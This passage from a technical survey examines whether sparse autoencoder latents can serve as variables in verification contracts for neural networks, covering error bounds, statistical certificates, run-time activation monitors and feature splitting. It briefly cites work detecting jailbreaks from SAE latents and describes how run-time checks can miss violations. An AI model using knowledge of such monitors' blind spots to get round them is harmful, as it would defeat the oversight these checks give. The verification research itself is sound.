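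Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma 3 1B and checked how often the sum of individual effects predicted the wrong direction of change. Across three behaviours, these mistakes had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error and 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR. Some correlation with SAR is unsurprising, because both numbers measure failures of the same additive model. The near-zero correlation with reconstruction error is more informative for choosing a dictionary. A dictionary with a small residual can still have latents that interact strongly, so the recursion can start with a small ε₀ and then add a large τ at every layer.

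### Attention and layer normalization

The recursion needs a bound for every kind of layer, but the published bound covers only MLPs. Attention is harder to bound because it moves information between tokens. In the prompt "The first letter of January is", information about January can reach the last token only through attention, so no function of that token's earlier code can predict it.

Manning-Coe and colleagues have made a start on attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another. They first subtract the average activation at each position and train the crosscoder on the differences. The part of the score that depends on both tokens' latents is then

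Σₖ Σⱼ zₖ z′ⱼ (W_Q dₖ)·(W_K dⱼ)

where z and z′ are the codes of the two tokens, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The product of the two vectors is a fixed number for each pair of latents, so a program can compute it once. In an example they plotted, one pair had a much larger coefficient than the rest, which suggests that a proof might need only a short list of pairs. With 32,000 latents, however, there would be about a billion coefficients to check. They haven't yet worked out how to treat the information that the attention head copies once the scores are fixed.

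Manning-Coe and colleagues have not analysed layer normalization in detail, though they mention training networks without it. Layer normalization divides each activation by its standard deviation, so when the standard deviation is close to zero, a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Implementations commonly add 10⁻⁵ to the variance to prevent division by zero, but the worst-case Lipschitz constant is still about 316. A useful constant therefore requires a proof that the activation's variance stays well above zero.

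### A residual limit at both ends

An engineer can avoid a running total of errors by writing a limit on the residual into every contract:

{z ∈ C, ‖r‖ ≤ ρ} f {z′ ∈ C′, ‖r′‖ ≤ ρ′}

The input activation is Dz + c + r, and the output activation is D′z′ + c′ + r′, with a new dictionary and a new code. If the next module's precondition allows every code in C′ and every remainder up to ρ′, the two contracts compose by the ordinary rule. After 12 modules, the twelfth contract gives the limit on the remainder, without any need to multiply bounds across modules.

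The work moves into the individual proofs. Suppose an engineer wants the same limit ρ at every interface and proves it with a Lipschitz constant alone, using a fixed rule that predicts z′ from z. If τ is the largest error of that rule, the proof needs

Kρ + τ ≤ ρ

For K = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, a limit of ρ = 1 is just enough. For K = 1 or more, no limit works unless the prediction is perfect, so the growth problem makes the contract impossible to prove.

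The new code describes the module's actual output, so it can absorb any part of the error that lies along the new dictionary's directions. Suppose the contract guarantees z₁ ≥ 1 and |a₃| ≤ 0.1, where z₁ = a₁ and no latent depends on a₃. The module outputs (a₁ + 2a₃, a₃/2), and the SAE at the next interface represents only the first number. If we keep the old code and predict the output as (z₁, 0), the error can reach 0.21. If we encode the output afresh, the new latent is at least 0.8 and the remainder is at most 0.05. The bound on the remainder is now half the original 0.1, even though the module can more than double the error.

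Most of the error has gone into widening the range of the new latent, whose lower limit fell from 1 to 0.8. If this happens at every module, the conditions on the latents will eventually become too loose to guarantee anything. Two-sided contracts therefore help most when later modules are insensitive to small changes in the latents, so that a wide range at one interface can lead to a narrow range at the next.

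Each module's ρ′ must also be proved for every activation that its precondition admits. CoVeNN's method of correcting ranges might help choose the limits, starting from the largest residual in a sample. No one appears to have tried this with SAE residuals.

Testing the modules separately is no substitute for these proofs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) uses two checks to compare a network with a simpler, readable program, such as one that solves small logic puzzles. The first tests each step of the program on what the network computed just before that step. The second runs the program from the beginning and compares its state with the network's after every step. Passing the first check guarantees much less about the whole program than about each step, because the failure rates add up, as they do in a chain of statistical contracts. With enough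 steps, it guarantees nothing about the whole program. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require both checks.

### The shape of the error term

A limit on the remainder's length is the simplest choice, but it can reject residuals that would do no harm. In the three-dimensional example, the next module computes a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃, and the latent clauses guarantee at least 0.8 when there is no remainder. A remainder r changes the output by r₁ − r₂ + 2r₃. For a given length, this change is largest when r points along (1, −1, 2) or directly against it, and its size is then √6 ‖r‖. The output is certain to stay positive only if

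ρ < 0.8/√6 ≈ 0.327

The worst remainder at this limit is about (−0.13, 0.13, −0.27), but the SAE never produces such a residual when the contract holds. It reconstructs the first coordinate exactly. Its error on the second is zero or negative, and a negative error raises the output. Only error on the third coordinate can lower the output, so a directional clause |a₃| ≤ τ is enough for any τ below 0.4.

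Interval clauses limit each coordinate separately. If all three limits equal τ, the output can fall by up to 4τ, so τ must be below 0.2. If the limits differ, the requirement is τ₁ + τ₂ + 2τ₃ < 0.8. Setting τ₁ and τ₂ to zero gives the directional result again, but only because the direction the SAE misses happens to be a coordinate axis. In a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, a box that allows an error of τ in each coordinate contains vectors up to about 45τ long.

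| Error term | Clause | Positive output guaranteed for |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖r‖ ≤ ρ | ρ below 0.327 |
| Equal intervals | each coordinate of r within ±τ | τ below 0.2 |
| Directional | third coordinate within ±τ, the others harmless | τ below 0.4 |

Intervals and directional clauses are also linear constraints, which suit verifiers better than a limit on the remainder's length. For an MLP, the natural directions are the ones its neurons read, and a clause for each neuron could limit how much the remainder changes that neuron's input. These clauses ignore any part of the remainder that the layer doesn't use. But the residual stream also carries the remainder past the layer to later modules, which may read other directions, so a contract would need clauses for those directions too.

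### Keeping the error as an interval

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, use intervals to carry a different approximation error through a proof. They want verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check, because verifiers can contain bugs. Such proofs can become very large, so the researchers first shrink the network by deleting neurons with similar ranges. They then add an interval to the next layer's bias that covers everything the deleted neurons could have contributed.

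In their example, three neurons have the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 0 and 0.09 to 0.11, and their output weights are 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the smaller network replaces them with this interval. Its set of possible outputs for each input always contains the original network's output.

The complete proof then has two independent parts. The first shows that the smaller network meets the specification for every value in the intervals, and the second shows that the intervals include every effect the deleted neurons could have. A verifier can represent an interval as a pair of inequalities or as an extra input with a limited range. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and have not yet implemented or evaluated it.

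The same division suits an SAE. The proxy that runs on reconstructions would serve as the smaller network, with an extra input for each coordinate of the residual. One proof would show that the proxy meets the postcondition for all allowed values of these inputs, and the other would show that the true residual stays within the allowed range. An engineer who found a tighter limit on the residual could replace the second proof and leave the first alone. The interval takes more computation to find for a residual than for deleted neurons, where it follows from ranges that a verifier computes quickly anyway. For a residual, someone has to propagate bounds through the whole encoder and decoder.

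### Moving the linear part into a known term

Part of the residual need not count as unknown at all. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicts between 15 and 72 percent of the residual's variance. Write this prediction as Ba + b₀ and the rest as s, so that e = Ba + b₀ + s. Substituting into a = Dz + c + e and collecting the terms in a gives

(I − B) a = Dz + c + b₀ + s

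where I is the identity matrix. If I − B has an inverse, the code determines the activation up to an error of (I − B)⁻¹s. For an SAE that only shrinks activations by 10 percent, B is 0.1 times the identity. The correction is then to divide by 0.9, and nothing remains unknown.

The correction fails for directions that the SAE misses completely, such as the third coordinate of the running example. The residual there equals the activation, so I − B is zero in those directions and has no inverse. The contract then needs an extra variable, with its own limits, for each missed direction. If the SAE nearly misses a direction, the inverse exists but magnifies the remaining error s. For example, if the SAE captures only a tenth of the activation along some direction, the correction multiplies s there by ten.

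If the measured percentages also held for the residual's total squared length, subtracting the linear prediction would shorten a typical residual by 8 to 47 percent. The contract would still need a proved limit on s, and that limit could be looser than the one on e because the regression fits only the average.

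## Statistical certificates and run-time checks

Proving a limit on the residual for every possible activation takes a lot of computation, and the proved limit may be too loose to use. It is easier to run the model on a few thousand prompts, measure the residuals, and conclude that a limit holds for nearly all prompts of the same kind. This conclusion doesn't cover other kinds of prompts or prompts designed by an attacker. Checking each activation while the model runs can partly address this limitation.

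### A bound on the model's loss that goes through the SAE

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Dibyanayan Bandyopadhyay and Asif Ekbal derive a statistical certificate for an SAE. It is an upper limit on a language model's risk, meaning its expected loss on new text in bits per token, and they calculate it from the proxy that runs on SAE reconstructions. They first run the SAE on calibration text and record every latent that becomes active. Then they measure three quantities on fresh text:

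R(M) ≤ R̂ + g + Δη + sampling terms

R̂ is the average loss of a proxy that may use only the recorded latents. The loss gap g is the average absolute difference between the model's loss and the unrestricted proxy's loss. The mismatch rate η is the share of fresh samples that need a latent missing from the record. On those samples the restricted proxy could behave very differently, so the bound adds the largest possible difference in loss, Δ. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average every prediction with a uniform distribution, which makes Δ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

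The sampling terms allow for an unrepresentative set of N fresh samples. For a confidence of 1 − β they are

2Δ √(ln(3/β) / 2N) + Δ √(ln(6/β) / 2N)

With the SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, 10,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the four parts of the bound are 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, about 7.9 in total. The bound is not vacuous, since it is well below the 17.0 bits of loss from a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

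Bounding the model's loss directly, with the same number of samples and no SAE, gives 5.5 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept the looser bound through the SAE because it can be low only if the reconstructions preserve much of what the model predicts, whereas the direct bound doesn't depend on the reconstructions.

### Llama-3-8B layer by layer

The loss gap falls steeply towards the end of the network:

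| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | Bound with unlimited samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 26.3 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 25.2 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 19.3 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| 28 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

At layers 4 to 16, the bound stays above 16.97 bits, the loss of a uniform guess, however many fresh samples are used. The bound effectively counts the gap g twice, because the proxy's loss already exceeds the model's by about g before the formula adds it. The model's own loss is 5.3 bits, so an SAE's bound can fall below the uniform guess only if its gap is below about 5.8 bits.

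Layer 16 meets that condition but fails because the mismatch term adds 0.9 bits. More calibration text might therefore make it pass. At layer 30, eight times as much calibration text cut the mismatch rate from 25 percent to 0.3 percent. Layers 4 to 12 would fail even with no mismatch.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also traced how the difference between the original and reconstructed activations grew from block to block. It became much larger within one or two blocks after early layers, but hardly grew after the last few. Late layers therefore have the advantage of less amplification as well as better reconstructions. The worst-case recursion for the error term bounds this growth, whereas these measurements are averages over ordinary text.

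The pattern may not be general, since the bounds at different depths were close together in GPT-2 Small. The two researchers also kept only the 64 largest latents in every SAE, although the SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B were trained with ReLU and no such cap, and the one for Llama-3-8B was trained with 192 active latents. Raising the cap to 128 made layer 30 easier to certify, so part of the large gap at early layers could be due to the cap.

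### Why a low average loss is not a contract

The certificate covers one SAE at one layer and concerns the loss at the end of the network. It guarantees nothing about the input to the next module. Two such certificates also can't be chained, because a proxy with reconstructions at both layers is a different network with its own loss gap.

The average also doesn't show how closely the proxy matches the model on any individual input. A proxy could match the model perfectly on 95 percent of inputs, be as wrong as possible on the rest, and still have an average gap of 0.9 bits. The layer-30 proxy's most likely next token matched the model's only 67 percent of the time. A postcondition such as "the model never recommends this action" could hold for the proxy but fail for the model on many prompts without contradicting the certificate.

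### Failure events whose probabilities add

A statistical contract needs a statement about each interface. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) extends Hoare logic to programs that make random choices by attaching a failure probability to each triple. The pre- and postconditions are still ordinary statements about a single state. By the union bound, if one step fails with probability at most δ₁ and the next with probability at most δ₂, the two in sequence fail with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂, whether or not the failures are independent.

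In their logic, the randomness comes from the program, and a triple must hold for every starting state that satisfies the precondition. A trained module usually computes a fixed function, so on any given activation it either meets its postcondition or doesn't. The probability therefore has to come from the inputs, such as prompts drawn at random from a service's traffic, and every δ depends on the distribution they are drawn from.

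For SAE contracts, let Bᵢ be the event that the residual at interface i is longer than ρᵢ at any token of a prompt. The contract at that interface has a tested part and a proved part:

Pr(Bᵢ) ≤ δᵢ  (tested)

{z ∈ Cᵢ, ‖e‖ ≤ ρᵢ} fᵢ {z′ ∈ Cᵢ₊₁}  (proved)

If a prompt meets the precondition of the whole chain and triggers none of the events, every residual is within its limit, so the proved parts compose by the ordinary rule and the final postcondition holds. For a prompt that meets the precondition, the postcondition can therefore fail only if at least one of the events happens, which has probability at most the sum of the δs.

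This division removes the residual clause, which takes the most computation to prove, from the proofs and checks it by measuring the residuals at the interface, which takes only one pass through the SAE. The remaining proofs still have to cover every activation that the clauses allow.

### The number of samples

Suppose there are 12 interfaces and an engineer wants each limit to fail on at most 0.1 percent of prompts, for a total of at most 1.2 percent. If the true rate at an interface were above 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing n random prompts without a violation would be below 0.999ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident about all 12 limits at once, the engineer can divide the 5 percent chance of error equally among them:

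0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05/12, so n ≥ 5,478

One run of the model gives the residuals at all 12 interfaces, so the same 5,478 prompts can be used to test every limit. If the test allows one violation at each interface, it needs about 7,600 prompts. The engineer has to fix the number of prompts in advance, as *ScenicProver* does, because stopping whenever the results look good would invalidate the confidence level. *ScenicProver* combines evidence by multiplying confidences, which assumes that the tests are independent. For this chain, independent tests would need about 5,460 separate prompts for each interface, or about 65,000 altogether, with no practical benefit.

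The engineer can also set the limits from a sample of n prompts. The largest residual in the sample is a valid statistical limit, although it can't serve as ρ in a worst-case proof. It is too low only if all n prompts missed the most extreme 0.1 percent, and the probability of that is again at most 0.999ⁿ.

Far fewer prompts are enough if only the total matters. It takes 249 clean prompts to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the joint rate, at which at least one of the 12 residuals exceeds its limit, is at most 1.2 percent. If the limits were fixed beforehand and all 5,478 prompts were clean, the joint rate would be at most 0.055 percent. Adding up separate rates gives a figure 22 times higher from the same data.

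If the engineer retrains the seventh module, the joint test result no longer applies, but the separate results for the interfaces before that module still hold. The interfaces after it now receive different activations and need new tests. *ScenicProver* claims that only changed components need re-testing. In a chain of neural modules, this holds only for worst-case proofs, because they don't depend on how often each activation occurs.

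If every clause in the chain were statistical, testing the final output directly would be simpler and would give a stronger guarantee. The loss certificate involved the same trade-off, since bounding the model directly gave a better bound than going through the SAE. Separate limits on the residual are worth including when proofs about the modules depend on them.

Activations within one text are correlated, so thousands of tokens from five texts are not thousands of independent samples. Failure rates also add up across tokens. If each interface failed on 0.1 percent of tokens, the sum over 12 interfaces and 1,000 tokens would be 12, which is not a useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the sum to 1.2 percent would require a failure rate of one in a million per token at each interface, and certifying that rate would take about 5.5 million independent samples. Treating the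 whole prompt as one sample, as in the definition of Bᵢ, avoids both problems.

Statistical certificates are harder to obtain for agents, because an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes chaining probabilistic contracts around a language model agent, covering the user's intent, the state of the world and the agent's physical movements. It lists estimating the probabilities from such dependent runs as an open problem.

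### What the failure rate averages over

A total of 1.2 percent can hide a kind of input on which the contract always fails. Suppose the limits fail on 0.2 percent of English prompts and on every prompt in some other language, which makes up 1 percent of the traffic. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.2%

If that language grows to half the traffic, the rate becomes 50.1 percent, although neither the model nor the dictionaries have changed.

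*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning components, keeps a separate guarantee for each situation and also combines them into one figure for the expected mix of situations. With SAE contracts, an engineer could immediately identify the problem language from the separate figures and recalculate the total whenever the mix changed. Each situation needs its own samples, so 20 situations would take about 20 times as many prompts as one. The method also fails for any situation that nobody listed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* states more generally that when engineers combine probabilistic guarantees into one for the whole system, they must keep each guarantee's assumptions about the input distribution.

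### Checking the clauses while the model runs

Engineers have another option when they can't prove an assumption in advance, which is to check it during operation. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe the effect on a contract with assumption A and guarantee G:

(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm)

The range monitor that Cheng and colleagues used for a steering network works this way. For an SAE contract, the system encodes the actual activation at an interface, computes the residual, and checks the features and residual against the contract's clauses before the next module runs. This check requires a calculation on only one activation, whereas the solver has to search over all of them.

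Checking one interface takes about 3 percent of the computation of a forward pass through a model with 2 billion parameters, so checking 12 would add about 40 percent. With 32,000 latents and 2,048 coordinates, the encoder takes about 66 million multiplications per token, and the decoder needs only the columns of the active latents.

Checking every interface may be unnecessary. If the system checks both the latents and the residual at one interface, for every token, the guarantee no longer depends on proofs about earlier modules, because any activation that violates the next precondition sets off the alarm. Only the modules after the last check have to be verified, so a later check leaves less to prove. However, a condition checked that late may nearly restate the postcondition, like *Prophecy*'s rule for the digit 5. The earlier contracts would still help explain why the late condition normally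 holds.

With a check in place, δ becomes a limit on how often the alarm goes off, rather than the probability of an undetected failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, make the same distinction for an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They use a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion to derive automatically which sequences of network outputs are certain to keep the aircraft on the taxiway. A monitor aborts the run when the outputs leave this set, so safety holds within the model however bad the network is.

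They used probabilities only to estimate how often the monitor would abort, based on the network's errors on 11,108 images. As the run got longer, the probability of an abort approached 1, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. Residual checks would have the same problem. If 1.2 percent of prompts set off an alarm and the alarms were independent, a task of 100 prompts would have a 70 percent chance of being interrupted.

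### What the system can do after an alarm

The simplest response is to stop before producing the next token. Bensalem and colleagues list milder ones for agents, such as restricting what the agent may do or handing control to a person. Any response needs its own safety argument. A chatbot can usually decline to answer without harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before.

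With a decoder condition, the system could also repair the activation. If the latents are within their limits but the residual is too long, it can shorten the residual to length ρ and pass on the new sum. The condition then holds by construction, so the next module's proof applies. The output may still be poor, because the model was not trained on such activations and the discarded part of the residual may have carried information it needed.

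A clause about latents can cause far more alarms than one about the residual. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every latent that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text for layer 30, which left 86 percent of the dictionary. The proxy's loss barely changed, but the share of samples that needed a missing latent rose from 0.3 percent to 89 percent. A contract that required all rare latents to be zero would therefore reject most ordinary text, even though most of those latents hardly affect the model's average loss. Capping their total contribution would be more practical.

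### When the inputs change

The statistical limits apply to the traffic from which the test prompts came. If that traffic changes, the δs may be wrong by any amount, and the old samples cannot reveal the error. The loss certificate has the same weakness. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15 percent of tokens with random ones and repeated the measurements, the bounds remained informative, but they were vacuous when all the tokens were random.

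A run-time check is valid for any input distribution. If an activation passes, the worst-case proof for the next module covers it, even if the prompt is unlike anything in the test set. A distribution shift can still trigger so many alarms that the system becomes unusable.

SAEs can also serve to detect the shift itself. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two quantities that a contract check would measure into one score:

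F = ‖e‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the median squared error in training and pᵢ is how often latent i was active there. A long residual raises the score, and so does strong activity in rare latents. They tested it on a small GPT-2 model that had learned only from children's stories without typos. With a threshold two standard deviations above the training average, the score accepted 97.7 percent of clean texts and flagged 99.8 percent of texts in which 80 percent of words had a typo. With typos in 20 percent of words, a corrupted text scored higher than a clean one only about 82 percent of the time.

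Results were weaker in harder cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used the number of additional active latents to separate successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, with 68 percent accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared an image's latents with the average latents of its predicted class. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the detector for a vision transformer also accepted an average of 26 percent of unfamiliar ones, and 84 percent on the hardest of eight datasets.

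These error rates would be a serious problem for a system that relied only on the statistical limits, because its guarantee would no longer apply after a missed shift. They matter less for a checked contract, which only has to reject activations outside the proved region, whether or not it can tell that a prompt is unusual. Comparing a few numbers with their limits does this exactly, apart from rounding.

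The check can catch only the errors that its clauses test for. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS points, one per line. When the line breaks are missing, the program reads only the first point and returns a wrong distance, but the monitor raises no alarm because every value it checks is in range. An SAE check can miss violations in a similar way when a latent stays at zero on text that its label covers.

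## Feature splitting and whether contract variables keep their identity

A contract that names a latent depends on which SAE the engineer trained. Another SAE trained on the same activations, with a larger dictionary or just a different random seed, may have no matching latent. Latents may therefore not be stable enough to serve as contract variables.

### How one latent becomes several

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Together they covered roughly the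 same tokens as the single latent in the smallest of these SAEs. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

The transformer itself treats digits differently. Neighbouring digits usually share one token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less than the letter latent does. Splitting therefore gives the contract a more useful variable here, because a postcondition such as "the next token is probably not a digit" might follow from the digit latent but not from the general one.

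Splitting can also remove a variable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general remains, although the network may use the general category.

SAEs split latents because training rewards sparsity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes has six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. If the dictionary instead has one latent for each of the nine combinations, a blue square activates only one. When the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, this lowers the sparsity penalty for a blue square from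 2λ to about 1.4λ without changing the reconstruction. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes training SAEs to give the shortest description of the activations, which sometimes favours the unsplit dictionary.

When a feature splits, the resulting latents need not be meaningful. In an experiment on how a language model keeps track of names in a sentence, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that SAEs split one yes/no attribute into ten or more latents, each active on a small group of examples with nothing obvious in common. Similar latents appeared with other seeds and other training data more often than chance, so overfitting can't fully explain them. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

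### What a larger dictionary adds

Some latents in a larger dictionary carry new information instead of splitting a latent from a smaller one. To tell the two kinds apart, Leask and colleagues insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent supplies information that was missing. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. As a shortcut, they call a latent novel if its cosine similarity with the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

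When the dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43 percent) were novel and 879 were reconstruction latents. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no latent close to it. Bussmann and Leask put the typical share of novel latents at about 35 percent in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a blog post on the same experiments. They call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and their counts support this. Adding a novel latent lowered the error in 628 of 657 cases, but adding a reconstruction latent also lowered it in 281 of 879. Classifying latents by the threshold therefore gives a different result from measuring the change in error for about a fifth of the dictionary.

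Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues had also seen latents split and merge as dictionaries grew. A contract clause may therefore need several old latents to describe one new latent.

Leask and colleagues looked for parts inside latents by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the dictionary directions of another SAE. It described 49,152 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so they could suggest how to restate a condition in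 a smaller dictionary. But they explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, too little for an exact translation.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the two SAEs together, with a penalty on latents that decompose easily. The ordinary SAE had one latent for both baked cookies and browser cookies, while the jointly trained SAE had a latent for the food alone. The food latent is a clearer variable, but an engineer who adopts the method gets another dictionary.

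### A different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

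On this test, two SAEs with 32,000 latents each for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one. Latents that fired least often were the least likely to recur, but some latents that didn't recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

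These figures depend on how the SAEs were trained. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues, who used small ReLU SAEs, found a match for 94 percent of latents between two SAEs of the same size. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked SAEs for a small arithmetic transformer over a long training run. Their reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. An engineer who stops training when the error levels off may therefore get a less reproducible dictionary than longer training would produce.

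Agreement between seeds would still not show that the latents match the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all among the most common.

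When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about two thirds of the variance. The test is harder than real data in one respect, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions are far more crowded than 50 or 100 in several thousand. But the features were recoverable, since TopK found them, so explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the features.

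### When two latents count as the same

A cosine threshold gives a yes/no answer, which doesn't suit latents that split. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give shares instead. They assign each latent a weight, its mean squared activation as a fraction of the dictionary's total. They then use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, to move the weights of one dictionary onto those of the other. Moving weight from latent i to latent j costs 2(1 − ρ), where

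ρ = E[zᵢ z′ⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] E[z′ⱼ²])

and E is an average over text. If the two latents are always proportional, ρ is 1. If they are never active together, it is 0.

Suppose a punctuation latent splits into three, each with the parent's direction and a third of its weight. Then ρ between the parent and each child is √(1/3), or about 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no match. The transport plan, restricted to these four latents, accounts for all of the parent's weight by sending a third to each child. Comparing only directions can also mislead, because the children have identical directions but no two of them are ever active together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that similarity in direction and similarity in activation can disagree completely, with either one high and the other low, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly.

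Two SAEs trained with different seeds on a tiny model of children's stories each had a latent that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The transport plan sent 98.75 percent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this was only 54.76 percent of the weight the second received. The first latent was therefore close to being a part of the second, which a single similarity score would not have shown.

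The shares are averages over a sample of text, and they changed when the researchers switched from stories about family to stories about animals. Suvorikova and colleagues add that a large share doesn't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output. Rare latents matched worst, and across three larger models, the latents holding the last 10 percent of the weight accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total cost. The method can suggest how to restate a contract in a new dictionary, but a worst-case guarantee needs a proof that the restatement is correct.

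### Whether contracts need permanent variables

The case against SAE latents can be written as a short argument:

1. Contracts need variables that stay fixed.
2. SAE latents change with the size of the dictionary and the random seed.
3. Therefore SAE latents are unfit to be contract variables.

The evidence that latents change between SAEs is good, especially for large TopK SAEs. But combining {P} f {Q} with {Q} g {R} only requires both proofs to use the same Q, and hence the same SAE at that interface. If the engineer stores the SAE's weights with the contract, every latent stays the same function of the activation for as long as the contract is in use. Training the SAE with another seed might have made the proofs easier or harder, but it can't make a finished proof wrong. Different interfaces can even use dictionaries of different sizes.

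The stored weights must include the encoder, because the dictionary alone doesn't determine the code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well with different active latents. For example, if a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the activation (3, 3) is both three times the first plus three times the second and the sum of the last two.

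A single proof needs one frozen SAE at each interface, so the fact that latents can change is no objection to it. It is a stronger objection when a module is retrained. If engineers retrain f but not g, they only have to prove f's contract again. But retraining may move a concept to a new direction, so that the old latent no longer tracks it, or make the residual larger. If they train a new SAE to fix this, they have to restate Q and can't reuse the proof about g unchanged.

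The objection also applies when a specification is first written in words. Someone has to choose the latents that stand for "the text mentions a weapon", and two engineers who train SAEs with different seeds may choose latents that are active on different texts. Both could complete valid proofs and still disagree about whether a particular activation meets the specification. They could reduce this risk by training several SAEs and using only the latents that recur, which also had higher interpretability scores in Paulo and Belrose's tests. But safety conditions are often about rare concepts, whose latents are the least likely to recur.

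### Translating a contract after a split

Suppose the old dictionary has a latent p for punctuation, and two contracts meet at the interface:

{P} f {p ≥ 1}

{p ≥ 1} g {R}

In the new dictionary, u₁ responds to commas, u₂ to full stops and u₃ to question marks. The engineer can prove a separate contract about g for each child:

{u₁ ≥ 1} g {R},  {u₂ ≥ 1} g {R},  {u₃ ≥ 1} g {R}

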